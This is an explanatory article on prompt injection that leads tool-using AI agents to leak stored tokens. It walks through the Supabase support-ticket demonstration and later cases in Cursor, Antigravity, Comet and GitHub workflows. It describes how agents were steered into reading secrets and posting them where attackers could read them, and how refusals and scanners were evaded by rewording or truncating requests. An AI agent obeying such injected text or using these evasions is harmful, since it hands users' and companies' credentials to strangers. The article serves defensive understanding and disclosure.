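# How injected text makes AI agents send out stored tokens with their own web, email and database tools

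## What the attack is and why permitted tools are enough

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database query, a web request or an email program, and reading the results. Companies give agents access to systems that hold passwords, API keys and other credentials. The same agents often read text from outsiders, such as web pages, incoming mail and customer complaints. An outsider can write something there that the agent takes as an instruction to look up a stored credential and send it somewhere the outsider can read it. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2025, a support ticket was enough to make an agent leak integration tokens from a database hosted on Supabase.

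Each step of the attack uses a tool that the agent has permission to use, in a way the tool allows, so the attacker doesn't need to guess a password or exploit a bug in the database or the mail server.

### The agent loop

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent acts. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions and writes a structured request to use one of them. The host, the ordinary software around the model, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may then choose another tool.

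Suppose a shop owner asks an agent which customers are still waiting for a refund. The model writes a query on the complaints table, and the host runs it and returns the complaints as text. The model uses that text to decide whether to answer or to look up something else, perhaps the payment records. Nobody programmed the sequence in advance. The agent is useful because what it reads can change what it does next, and the attack relies on this too.

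Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. The user's application runs a separate client for each server it connects to, and a server might offer files, a database or another company's API. The client requests the server's list of tools, the model picks one, and the client sends the call and returns the result. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own.

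Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to other servers. But the host combines what the servers return, and the model reads all of it. A sentence from the ticket server can therefore lead the model to call the database server, even though the two servers never communicate directly.

To guard against this, the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the user what a call contains before sending it, to avoid exfiltration (moving data to a place where an attacker can read it). Each developer decides whether to follow these recommendations, and there are many developers. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits. That figure overstates the number of users, since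 automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, but a study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories by February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

### One stream of text

"Token" can mean one of the small units of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of a word, but security engineers also use it to mean a credential. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, quote the definition of an access token as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client". From here on, "token" means only the credential, because that is what attackers want.

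An agent's model receives all its input as one continuous sequence, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the web page it has just fetched. Developers label the parts to show which came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to obey the user's text and treat the tool's text as information. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model has to learn to respect them.

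*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which send the field's contents separately from the command so that the database never runs them. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection that way.

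Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the style of a text outweighed its label in the internal activity of four models. They trained small classifiers on this activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled messages from real users as tool output. The classifiers still gave those messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and at most a 20 percent probability of being tool output.

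The effect also appeared in agents' behaviour. Ye and colleagues put the same command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 percent of the time where the classifiers rated the command least like user text and 70 percent where they rated it most like user text. In a separate test, plain injected commands succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time for every model but one. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised success to between 56 and 70 percent. The researchers conclude that models resist attacks they have learned to recognise, but do not reliably track where text comes from. The classifiers covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the measurement may not apply to the largest current models.

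### Prompt injection

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison recalls coining the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and may never see the injected text.

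The injected text can arrive through anything the agent reads. A web page can carry it in lettering too small or too pale for a person to notice, and an email can deliver it to the inbox. Many database rows also hold whatever a customer typed into a form, though people tend to think of a company's database as the company's own writing. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The system follows that line instead of its instructions to score the CV.

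Injected text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that took the form of a friendly work email about a restructuring. The email included a to-do list and said that the reader's assistant had authority to fetch employee details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests when a user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI compares it to social engineering, in which a con artist gets staff to break rules by sounding plausible.

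### The lethal trifecta

An agent can follow an injected instruction without leaking anything. Theft becomes possible when the same agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta."

An email assistant combines access to a private inbox, exposure to text from anyone who knows the address, and the ability to send mail. A stranger can email it claiming that the owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to another address. If the model complies, the stranger can take over the owner's accounts. The same message could still mislead an assistant that can't send or forward mail, but that assistant would have no way to deliver the resets.

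People often assemble the combination without noticing. Willison complains that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and each tool may be harmless alone. The third element, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. Any tool that can make a web request can carry data in the address it requests, and so can an image that loads by itself or a link that the user clicks. The trifecta tests what an agent could do and doesn't estimate how often an attack succeeds. It is still the right place to start when judging an agent that holds tokens, because it requires only a list of the agent's tools and the data they can reach.

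### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case on a commercial timesharing system involving a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

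Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the system and another from the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that ends up using it for someone who lacks that authority.

An agent with database access gets its authority from the company that installed it and the employee who gave it a task, but some of the text that steers it comes from a stranger. When an injected instruction leads it to read a table of tokens, the database receives a valid login and a well-formed query. When it emails the tokens out, the mail server receives a message from an account with the right to send. Both checks pass because the agent does have permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) states, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues therefore want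 systems to check, at each tool call, whether the right person authorised that specific action, since the agent's possession of a credential shows very little about that.

Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler was to give it a separate handle for each file, which both identified the file and carried the permission to write to it. That works when the confusion is over whose permission applies, but an agent has a worse problem. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), which examines agents that leak data through web requests, the agent is confused about what the user wanted, because it cannot reliably tell a user's request to open a page from instructions inside the page. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. This standard is demanding but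 practical, because a reviewer can work out the possible damage without predicting what any model will do.

### Why a token is worth more than most data

A token is short enough to fit in a subject line or at the end of a web address, whereas copying out a large customer table takes many requests or one conspicuous file. Jones and Hardt discourage programmers from putting tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to log them. An attacker who owns the server can use that log to collect the token.

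Jones and Hardt's standard covers bearer tokens, which any holder can use without proving identity. Some expire within an hour, but others last until somebody revokes them, and often nobody does. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64 percent of the leaked credentials the firm had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks and has an interest in the problem looking large, though testing whether a credential works leaves little room for interpretation.

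A stolen token can open other systems. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, to export data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the attackers then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations. The case shows how thieves use stolen tokens to look for more credentials, but Larsen and colleagues do not describe a prompt injection, so it is not evidence of how easily agents leak them. Thieves search ordinary business records because staff paste credentials into chats and tickets when something has broken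 and a colleague needs access quickly. GitGuardian traces about 28 percent of the incidents it sees to places outside code repositories, such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, which companies now also connect to agents.

### Where a defender can stop a leak

A leak of this kind runs through four points, and a defender can act at each.

The first is **the text coming in**. A content filter, a program or model that looks for malicious text, can inspect a page or a ticket before the agent reads it. OpenAI reports that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

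The attack next requires the model to follow the injected text. Training makes this much less likely, and the model refuses in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of. But refusal is probabilistic, and an attacker can try again with different wording.

**The read** is the step where the agent fetches the token. If the agent's database login cannot open the table of tokens, the agent cannot get them from that table, even if a ticket persuades the model to try, because the database enforces the limit. But some tasks need that access, and tokens also turn up in tables and messages where nobody expected them.

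The last step is **sending the token out**. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers this by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making an agent much less useful. Even if the agent has already read the token and written the request that would send it, a rule outside the model that permits only a few approved destinations can still stop the token from leaking, provided that outsiders can't read anything at those destinations.

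## The Supabase support-ticket demonstration, step by step

General Analysis, a company that works on defences for AI agents, published the demonstration in mid-2025. Supabase provides developers with databases that run on PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, and publishes an MCP server through which an agent can query them. The researchers connected this server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude. They wrote instructions into a support ticket. When the developer in their scenario asked about recent tickets, the agent copied stored tokens into the ticket's conversation, where the customer could read them.

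The demonstration is not based on any known theft. Willison (2025), who quoted the post on 6 July, writes that the researchers "imagine a scenario". Tansive, which makes an open-source runtime for agents, built a defence against the attack and describes the attack as simulated. Later accounts are less precise. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* calls the case a data leak, and *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, calls it an "incident" and mentions a post-mortem.

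Researchers were still citing the case in November 2026. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the General Analysis post, and *MAP* (2026) cites Pomerium's account. All of these works trace back to the same demonstration, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Three tables and three people

The example is a customer support system with two working tables, support_tickets and support_messages. A third table, integration_tokens, holds API keys, which Tansive says should never be revealed.

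Pomerium, which sells software that controls agents' access to tools, sets out who can do what:

| Person | Database role | What the role permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | anon | Opening a ticket and adding messages to it |
| Support worker | support | Reading tickets and replying to them, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer, working through Cursor | service_role | Running any SQL command on any table |

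The first two roles are sensibly narrow. A customer can't read the token table directly or by fooling the support worker, who can't read it either. The developer's role is far broader. That might be tolerable if the developer typed every command, but here an agent writes the commands after reading what customers have written.

### Row-level security and the role that bypasses it

Most business databases keep many customers' records in the same table. If a program can read the whole table, its programmer must filter every query by customer, and one forgotten filter exposes every customer's records. Row-level security moves the filter into the database. Cockroach Labs, another database maker, gives the example of a bank that restricts access to customer records by role or department. Supabase suggests policies that limit users to the data of their own tenant, the customer organisation they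 belong to.

A policy is a condition that a row must meet for a particular role to see it. On the tickets table, the condition might be that the customer number in the row matches the customer who is asking. PostgreSQL adds this condition to every query the role sends, so two customers can send the same request for "all tickets" and each will get only their own. A similar condition on new rows can prevent one customer from adding messages to another's ticket. If a table has row-level security switched on but no policy for a role, that role sees no rows.

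Some programs, such as one that sends monthly invoices, need access to every customer's records. PostgreSQL therefore lets an administrator exempt a role from the policies, and Supabase provides an exempt role called service_role. According to Supabase's documentation, as quoted by Pomerium, the keys for this role "should never be used in the browser or exposed to customers".

The agent worked with service_role access and leaked the integration tokens, but not a service_role key, which is also a token. The customer didn't need the key because their words could steer an agent that already had its access.

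### The leak, in order

The attacker opens a ticket through the public support form. The ticket contains an ordinary question for the support desk and instructions for Claude inside Cursor to read the token table and post its contents as a new message on the ticket, quickly and with almost no comment. The attacker also adds a note telling any support bot to leave the instructions alone. The database checks whether the anon role may add this message to this ticket and allows it, because customers are supposed to write on their own tickets. Row-level security controls who can add a row, regardless of what the message means.

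At this point the tokens are still safe. A support worker who opened the ticket would see a strange message and might report it. An automated assistant with the support role might follow the instructions, but its query on integration_tokens would fail because the role has no rights to that table. To get the tokens, the attacker needs an assistant with access to that table to read the ticket.

The developer then asks Cursor for the latest tickets. The developer is an employee who is allowed to see them, so an identity check passes. According to Pomerium, the agent loads the database's structure and then fetches the newest ticket's messages. The row policies don't apply because the agent is using service_role. This makes no difference yet, since the support role could read the same ticket.

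The database returns the messages, including the attacker's instructions, and the model reads them all. No permission check applies at this step, so what happens next depends on whether the model treats the instructions as text to report to the developer or as commands to follow. In the demonstration, the model followed them.

The agent then writes a query that selects every row in integration_tokens. PostgreSQL allows it because service_role may read the table and no policy limits which rows it gets. A narrower role would have stopped the attack at this step. PostgreSQL has no information about why the agent wants the rows. The agent might have sent much the same query if the developer had asked which integrations had expired.

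Next, the agent inserts the tokens into support_messages as a new message on the attacker's ticket. The service_role permission allows this too, and the message is as well-formed as any other in the table. The support role could have made a similar insertion, because support workers reply to tickets, but it would have had no tokens to include.

Finally, the customer refreshes the ticket page and sees the tokens. Row-level security does apply to this request but allows it, because customers may read the messages on their own tickets. The restrictions on integration_tokens protect only the rows of that table, so they don't cover a token that the agent has copied into a message.

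An approval prompt could also have stopped the leak. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) notes that Cursor and most similar programs ask the user to approve each tool call. The leak therefore succeeds only if the developer approves both the token query and the insertion, or has turned the prompts off. Unlike the database checks, a prompt lets someone who knows the purpose of the task judge whether the action fits it. Supabase warns, however, that users tire of the prompts.

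The planted text named both the editor and the table, which the researchers knew but a stranger would have to guess. I wouldn't count on that for much protection, because Supabase's server includes a tool that lists the tables, so the agent can find the table's name itself. Neither Willison nor Pomerium says how often the model obeyed the planted text, and a result from a 2025 model wouldn't show how often current models would. But the database will still accept the same commands from an agent that has the same access.

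*Systematization of Knowledge* argues that the attack was detectable because no normal support task involves the integration_tokens table. That is true of support work, but the query came from a developer's session, and developers sometimes have good reason to inspect it. An alert that someone reads an hour later also helps the company cancel the tokens, but the customer may already have copied them.

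### The database as both store and exit

The agent reads the tokens from the company's database and writes them back to the same database, and the customer collects them through the company's own support page. Because the agent never contacts an outside server, a firewall that blocked it from every unfamiliar web address would not have stopped any of these steps.

Willison observes that most attacks of this kind rely on a user combining several MCP servers, but Supabase's server could supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta alone. It needs only one tool, execute_sql, which runs raw SQL and can therefore read the ticket, read the tokens and write the reply. A reviewer who counted tools would see a single database connection and might easily conclude that the agent had no way to communicate with outsiders.

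SQL can also copy data from one table to another in a single command, without the tokens appearing in the text that the model reads or writes. A filter that searches the model's output for API keys would then miss them. General Analysis's attack did not depend on this, since Pomerium describes separate commands for reading and writing, but it is a reason to check what a database command can do as well as what text it returns.

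The ticket was convenient for the attacker because it could both deliver the instructions and display the stolen tokens. Delivery addresses, comments and error logs can also carry injected instructions. If a developer's question leads the agent to one of these records, the agent reads a stranger's text while it has the developer's access. The attacker still needs somewhere to read the result, such as a public comment page or a field in the attacker's own account.

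A reviewer therefore has to check where the agent can write and who can read what it writes. In this example, the agent can write to every table, including one that customers regularly read. Willison notes that a read-only setting would have blocked this way of sending data out.

### Supabase's reply

In a formal reply published on 16 September 2025, Supabase accepted that the attack works in the setup General Analysis described. It wrote that no security team would approve this setup, but that many people now build software alone with AI help and work directly on the production database, which holds real customers' data. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to that database, and to use test data or anonymised copies instead.

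Supabase also said in its reply that there had been no reported case of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. This does not contradict the General Analysis headline, "Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database", which is about what can happen. The demonstration exposed one table, but the agent's role could read the others too. Supabase's statement is some evidence that thefts were not widespread, but weaker evidence that there were none, because this kind of leak produces no failed login and a customer might never notice it. Supabase also has an obvious interest in reporting no leaks. Still, Pomerium names no victim, although it writes of a leak.

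General Analysis and Supabase appear to contradict each other on row-level security. General Analysis wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that service_role "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". Supabase replied that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the protections "remain fully enforced". Supabase is right that connecting an MCP server does not switch off anyone's policies, and the customer and the support worker remained subject to theirs throughout. But the agent used a role that bypasses those policies, as General Analysis said, and Supabase concedes in its next sentence that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. "Fully enforced" is therefore a poor description of what happened, because row-level security did not restrict the agent's access to the token table, and readers could easily think it did.

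Supabase also says that the problem comes from the way language models interact with tools and is not specific to MCP. It points to similar problems with GitHub's MCP server, Claude Desktop and a WhatsApp server. A co-founder of General Analysis agreed, writing in July 2025 that the flaw was technically not Supabase's responsibility. The co-founder blamed a combination of unsanitised data in the model's input, models that cannot distinguish instructions from data, and too much access for Cursor. An agent with the same access to the database through some other connection would have the same weakness. I think the server's design still matters, though, because a tool that runs any SQL command with an exempt role lets an attacker do much more than one that can only look up a ticket by number.

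The word "default" causes some of the confusion. Supabase says the researchers used a default MCP server, while Willison notes, in fairness to Supabase, that its documentation already recommended a read-only configuration. Both statements can be true, because the server can write unless the user chooses the read-only option.

In its September reply, Supabase also corrected what it called a misconception in the post. It said it had never hosted an MCP server, and that developers ran the open-source software themselves or used another company's service. This is now out of date, because by July 2026 Supabase was offering the server at its own web address. Where the server runs has little bearing on the attack, which depends on the access the server gives the agent.

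The companies disagree about the remedy. In July 2025 a Supabase engineer who worked on the server wrote that recent changes, including warnings around the query results, had stopped the published attacks. The engineer also called prompt injection a generally unsolved problem. The chief executive of General Analysis replied that these fixes would not work and that effective security had to sit above the MCP layer. By September, Supabase had moved partway towards that view, writing that its guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

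### The disclosure dispute

The Supabase engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's responsible disclosure process or answered its messages. Under such a process, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to deal with it before publishing, so that attackers don't learn of it first. The complaint has no bearing on whether the attack works.

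Others in the same public discussion were unsympathetic to Supabase. One objected that the only listed way to report security flaws to Supabase went through the platform HackerOne and required researchers to accept terms the commenter considered onerous. Another asked what the point of the reporting process was if the remedy was to give the model more instructions and put more warnings in the documentation.

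That second objection has some merit, but I think it goes too far. Advance notice is most useful when a company can repair the flaw before anyone hears of it, and Supabase could not repair the underlying weakness in language models. It could have used the time to warn customers whose agents had write access to production data. But the public demonstration also helped those customers, because they could disconnect their agents without waiting for Supabase. A reasonable amount of notice depends partly on what the two companies said to each other before publication, and the engineer's complaint gives only one side. Supabase left the complaint out of its September reply.

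## Other cases in which agents sent out credentials

The agent in the Supabase demonstration could read every table in a database. An agent with far less access can still leak credentials, because people also keep them in project files and mailboxes, and automated build systems pass them to the programs they run. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, researchers got agents to leak credentials from all of these places.

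### A login token in a project's files

In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (2025), Marina Simakov attacked Cursor, the code editor from the Supabase demonstration, through Jira, which software teams use to track tasks and bugs. Developers connect Cursor to Jira so that the agent can read and answer their tickets. Many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from customer-service systems such as Zendesk, so a stranger who emails the support address can put text where a developer's agent may read it.

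The credential was a JSON Web Token, a signed string that many websites accept as proof that a user has logged in. It was stored in the project's code repository. Simakov's first ticket asked for API keys. Cursor refused and said in its displayed reasoning that it should not search for sensitive data. Simakov then replaced "API keys" with a harmless word, and Cursor found the token and sent it out.

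Simakov got the token out in two ways. In one, Cursor sent a web request to a site the attacker controlled, with the token in the address, so the attacker could read it in the site's logs. In the other, Cursor posted the token as a comment on the Jira ticket. Colleagues with access to the ticket could read the comment, and so could the attacker if the company's systems copied Jira comments back to Zendesk.

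The attack needs Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the agent calls tools without asking the user first. Zenity Labs says this setting is common because approving every call is exhausting, but gives no figures.

In a second test, Simakov planted dummy Amazon cloud keys outside the repository, in one of the developer's own folders, and turned on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection. The setting did not prevent the agent from reading external files. Cursor rejected several tickets on security grounds. The ticket that worked looked like a troubleshooting request, and an encoded part of it described the file and the keys without naming either. Cursor found the keys and prepared to send them, but Simakov had turned auto-run off as a precaution, so the keys were not sent. The post also lists auto-run as on for this setup, so there is some doubt about how much of the search ran unattended.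 The test is good evidence that Cursor would look for the keys, and somewhat weaker evidence that it would have sent them.

Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor's team replied that it was a known issue. They advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files in a *.cursorignore* file, which is meant to keep the agent away from them. The first piece of advice is hard to apply here because a company has good reason to trust its own Jira and may have forgotten that strangers' emails end up in it.

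### Cloud keys in a file the agent was not supposed to open

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed in November 2025 that a list of forbidden files has its own weakness. Antigravity is Google's code editor, and its agent runs on the Gemini model. In PromptArmor's scenario, a user who wants to connect an application to an Oracle accounting product gives the agent the address of an online guide. Halfway down the guide, an attacker has written instructions in one-point type for the agent to submit code and credentials to a nonexistent tool that will supposedly help the user understand the integration.

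The user's Amazon cloud keys were in a *.env* file, a plain text file where programmers often keep a project's settings and passwords. The user had listed the file in *.gitignore*, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of the shared repository. By default, Antigravity stops the agent from opening files on that list, so its file-reading tool failed. The agent then printed the file with an ordinary terminal command, which this restriction did not cover.

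The agent ran a short script that put the keys and some of the user's code into a web address. It then started a browser subagent, a second agent that operates a web browser, and told it to open the address. The address was on webhook.site, a public service where anyone can set up a page and read the requests sent to it. Antigravity restricts its browser to an allowlist of sites, but Google had included webhook.site in the default list.

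PromptArmor used the settings Antigravity recommends to new users, which let the agent decide when a person should review a plan or a command. A user who was watching might still have stopped the attack, but Antigravity also has a screen for managing several agents at once, most of them in the background, so the user may well be looking at something else. The attack needs the browser tools to be on. PromptArmor found three other leaks that don't need them, but gave no details.

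Google already showed users a warning about data theft when they first opened the program. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google knew of the risk, so it published the attack without reporting it privately first. That reasoning is fair for prompt injection in general, but less convincing for the webhook.site entry, a specific mistake that Google could have corrected quickly if someone had pointed it out.

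Antigravity had another leak seven months later. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) hid instructions in the title of a web page and made them look like a damaged build log with a recovery procedure. Their attack combined the agent's ability to display images in the chat with its access to environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program. Programmers often put API keys in these variables.

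### A one-time code that did not exist before the attack

Cursor and Antigravity leaked credentials that somebody had left in a file. In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser maker Brave, got an agent to have a new credential issued. The agent was the assistant built into Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity. The credential was a one-time code, a short-lived password that a website emails to someone who is logging in.

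The instructions were in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the discussion and pressed Comet's button for summarising a page. From there the assistant worked through the following steps without any further input:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
2. It went to the login page through a slightly different form of Perplexity's web address. The browser treated this as a separate site, so the user's existing login did not apply.
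3. It entered the email address, and Perplexity emailed a code.
4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
5. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

Anyone reading the discussion could see the reply, and the attacker could use the code in it to take over the user's Perplexity account. The code soon expires, so the attacker would have to watch for the reply, but a simple program can do that.

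Deleting stored credentials would not have prevented this leak, because the code did not exist until the assistant requested it. The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule, stops a script on one website from reading pages on another, so a Reddit page normally can't read someone's Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the policy is useless here, because the assistant moves between sites as the user does, with all of the user's logins.

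Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August 2025 suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added a note that further testing had shown Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, so the one clean test had not proved that the fix worked. Brave was building its own browsing agent at the time and benefits when a competitor looks unsafe, but Perplexity did not dispute the flaw.

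### Tokens in automated GitHub workflows

In these cases a person had to start the agent. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, an outsider can often do that too. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events in a repository, such as a new bug report. Each workflow runs on a temporary machine, which often receives tokens for posting replies or publishing software. Maintainers have added agents to these workflows to sort bug reports (called issues) and review proposed changes (called pull requests). On many public projects anyone can open an issue, which may start an agent that can access tokens.

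In *PromptPwnd* (2025), Daelman attacked the workflow Google used to sort issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The workflow copied the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

Google had given the agent only tools to print text and to view, comment on and edit issues. It had no tool for making web requests. Daelman wrote an issue complaining about a broken login button, followed by text that looked like an addition to the project's own instructions for the agent. The agent replaced the text of the issue with the Gemini key and the GitHub token, which anyone could have read if the repository had been public.

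Daelman ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no Google token leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman's employer, Aikido, sells a scanner for such flaws. It says that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, but that only some of the workflows it found are confirmed to be exploitable.

Google's workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, which is a sound way to stop an outsider from slipping commands into the script that runs the workflow. This does nothing against prompt injection, because the model still reads the text, but a reviewer could easily assume that it protects against both.

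The GitHub versions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a better default. They run only when triggered by someone with permission to change the repository, though maintainers can turn this restriction off. In Daelman's tests of Claude Code, doing so almost always made it possible to leak a powerful GitHub token, even when the agent fetched the issue with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports widespread misconfiguration of AI workflows, in repositories with more than 200,000 stars between them. Stars are users' bookmarks, so this total measures the repositories' popularity rather than their number.

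#### Three vendors, one method

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control" on agents from three vendors. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the researchers put instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review in the title of a pull request. The agent ran commands, extracted credentials and published them as a security finding or in the workflow's log. Google's Gemini CLI Action revealed a full API key after reading an issue's title and comments. For GitHub's Copilot Agent, the researchers put the instructions in an HTML comment, which the model reads but GitHub does not display.

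Copilot had more protection than the other two, including a filter on environment variables and a network firewall, but the attack got past both. All the stolen credentials left through GitHub. An agent that works on GitHub has to reach GitHub, so a firewall that only checks destinations will let such a leak through.

Two of the agents start automatically, but Copilot reads the issue only after a maintainer assigns it to Copilot. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* says that GitHub by default withholds a repository's secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the separate copies in which outsiders usually prepare their changes. The pull-request attack therefore depends on how the maintainers have set up the workflow.

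All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid the researchers $100 and blocked the agent from using *ps*, a command that lists running programs. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known design limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's change leaves the agent's tools as they were, and that Anthropic should have granted only the tools a security review needs. Guan also said the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle with different wording, though Guan had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

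#### A gap between two tools

Microsoft (2026) found a further flaw in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action. When an outsider could trigger the workflow, Anthropic protected its credentials by putting the tool for running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it had removed them. But the tool for reading files ran inside the main program, which still had the credentials. Linux makes a program's environment variables available as a file, so the agent could get the Anthropic API key by reading that file. Antigravity had the reverse problem, because it restricted the file reader but not the terminal.

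Microsoft's researchers presented their request as a compliance review and had the agent leave off the beginning of the key. The shortened key no longer looked like an API key, so the model was less likely to refuse to print it, and GitHub's scanner, which blanks out text in known credential formats, did not recognise it. Every key of this type begins with the same characters, so an attacker can put them back.

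Depending on the configuration, the agent could then send the key out in a web request, post it in a comment on an issue or write it to the workflow's log. The attacker can check the configuration beforehand because a public repository's workflow files are public. A web request would deliver the key only to the attacker, while anyone who could see the issue or the log could read a key posted there.

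Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had stopped the file reader from opening the sensitive system files. This is a stronger fix than Google's added warnings because it works however an attacker words the request, but it protects only the files that Anthropic thought to block.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out the later Antigravity attack by Odson and Morris and two reports about MCP servers. Commenters on the news-sharing site frontpage, discussing the Supabase demonstration in July 2025, mentioned similar flaws in the MCP servers of the database company Neon and the hosting company Heroku, but did not say whether a credential had leaked in either case.

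| Case | Source of the injected text | Where the credential lay | How it left, and who could read it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Jira (Zenity Labs) | Support ticket copied into Jira | Project repository | Web request, to the attacker; or Jira comment, to anyone who sees the ticket | Called it a known issue and gave users advice |
| Antigravity (PromptArmor) | Online guide | *.env* file | Browser request, to the attacker's page on a public service | Relied on an existing warning |
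| Comet (Chaikin and Sahib) | Reddit comment | New email in Gmail | Reddit reply, to the public | Released fixes that proved incomplete |
| Gemini CLI repository (Daelman) | GitHub issue | Workflow's environment variables | Edited issue, to anyone who can see the repository | Fixed the workflow within four days |
| "Comment and Control" (SecurityWeek) | Pull request title, issue text and comments | Machine running the workflow | GitHub comment or log, to anyone who can see it | One blocked command, added warnings, or a "known limitation" |
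| Claude Code Action (Microsoft) | GitHub issue or comment | Main program's environment variables | Web request, to the attacker; or comment or log, to anyone who can see it | Blocked the sensitive files within six days |

In five of the six cases, the agent could send out the credential through the same service where the attacker had planted the text, as it did in the Supabase demonstration. The attacker then needs no server and already knows where to look for the credential.

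The table can't show how likely any of the attacks is to succeed, because none of these reports gives a success rate over repeated attempts. Researchers also tend to publish only the attempt that worked, though Simakov is unusual in describing several that failed. Vendors have since replaced many of the models involved.

### Evidence of real attacks

All six cases are researchers' demonstrations. In the July 2025 discussion on frontpage, Willison was surprised at the lack of real-world attacks and suggested that too few people were yet using MCP to attract criminals. Another commenter thought that people who give agents full access might be the least likely to keep the records that would reveal a theft.

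The largest search for real attempts came from Google in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. They had Gemini sort the results by intent and checked what remained by hand. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks, notes to AI summarisers and efforts to make assistants recommend a particular business.

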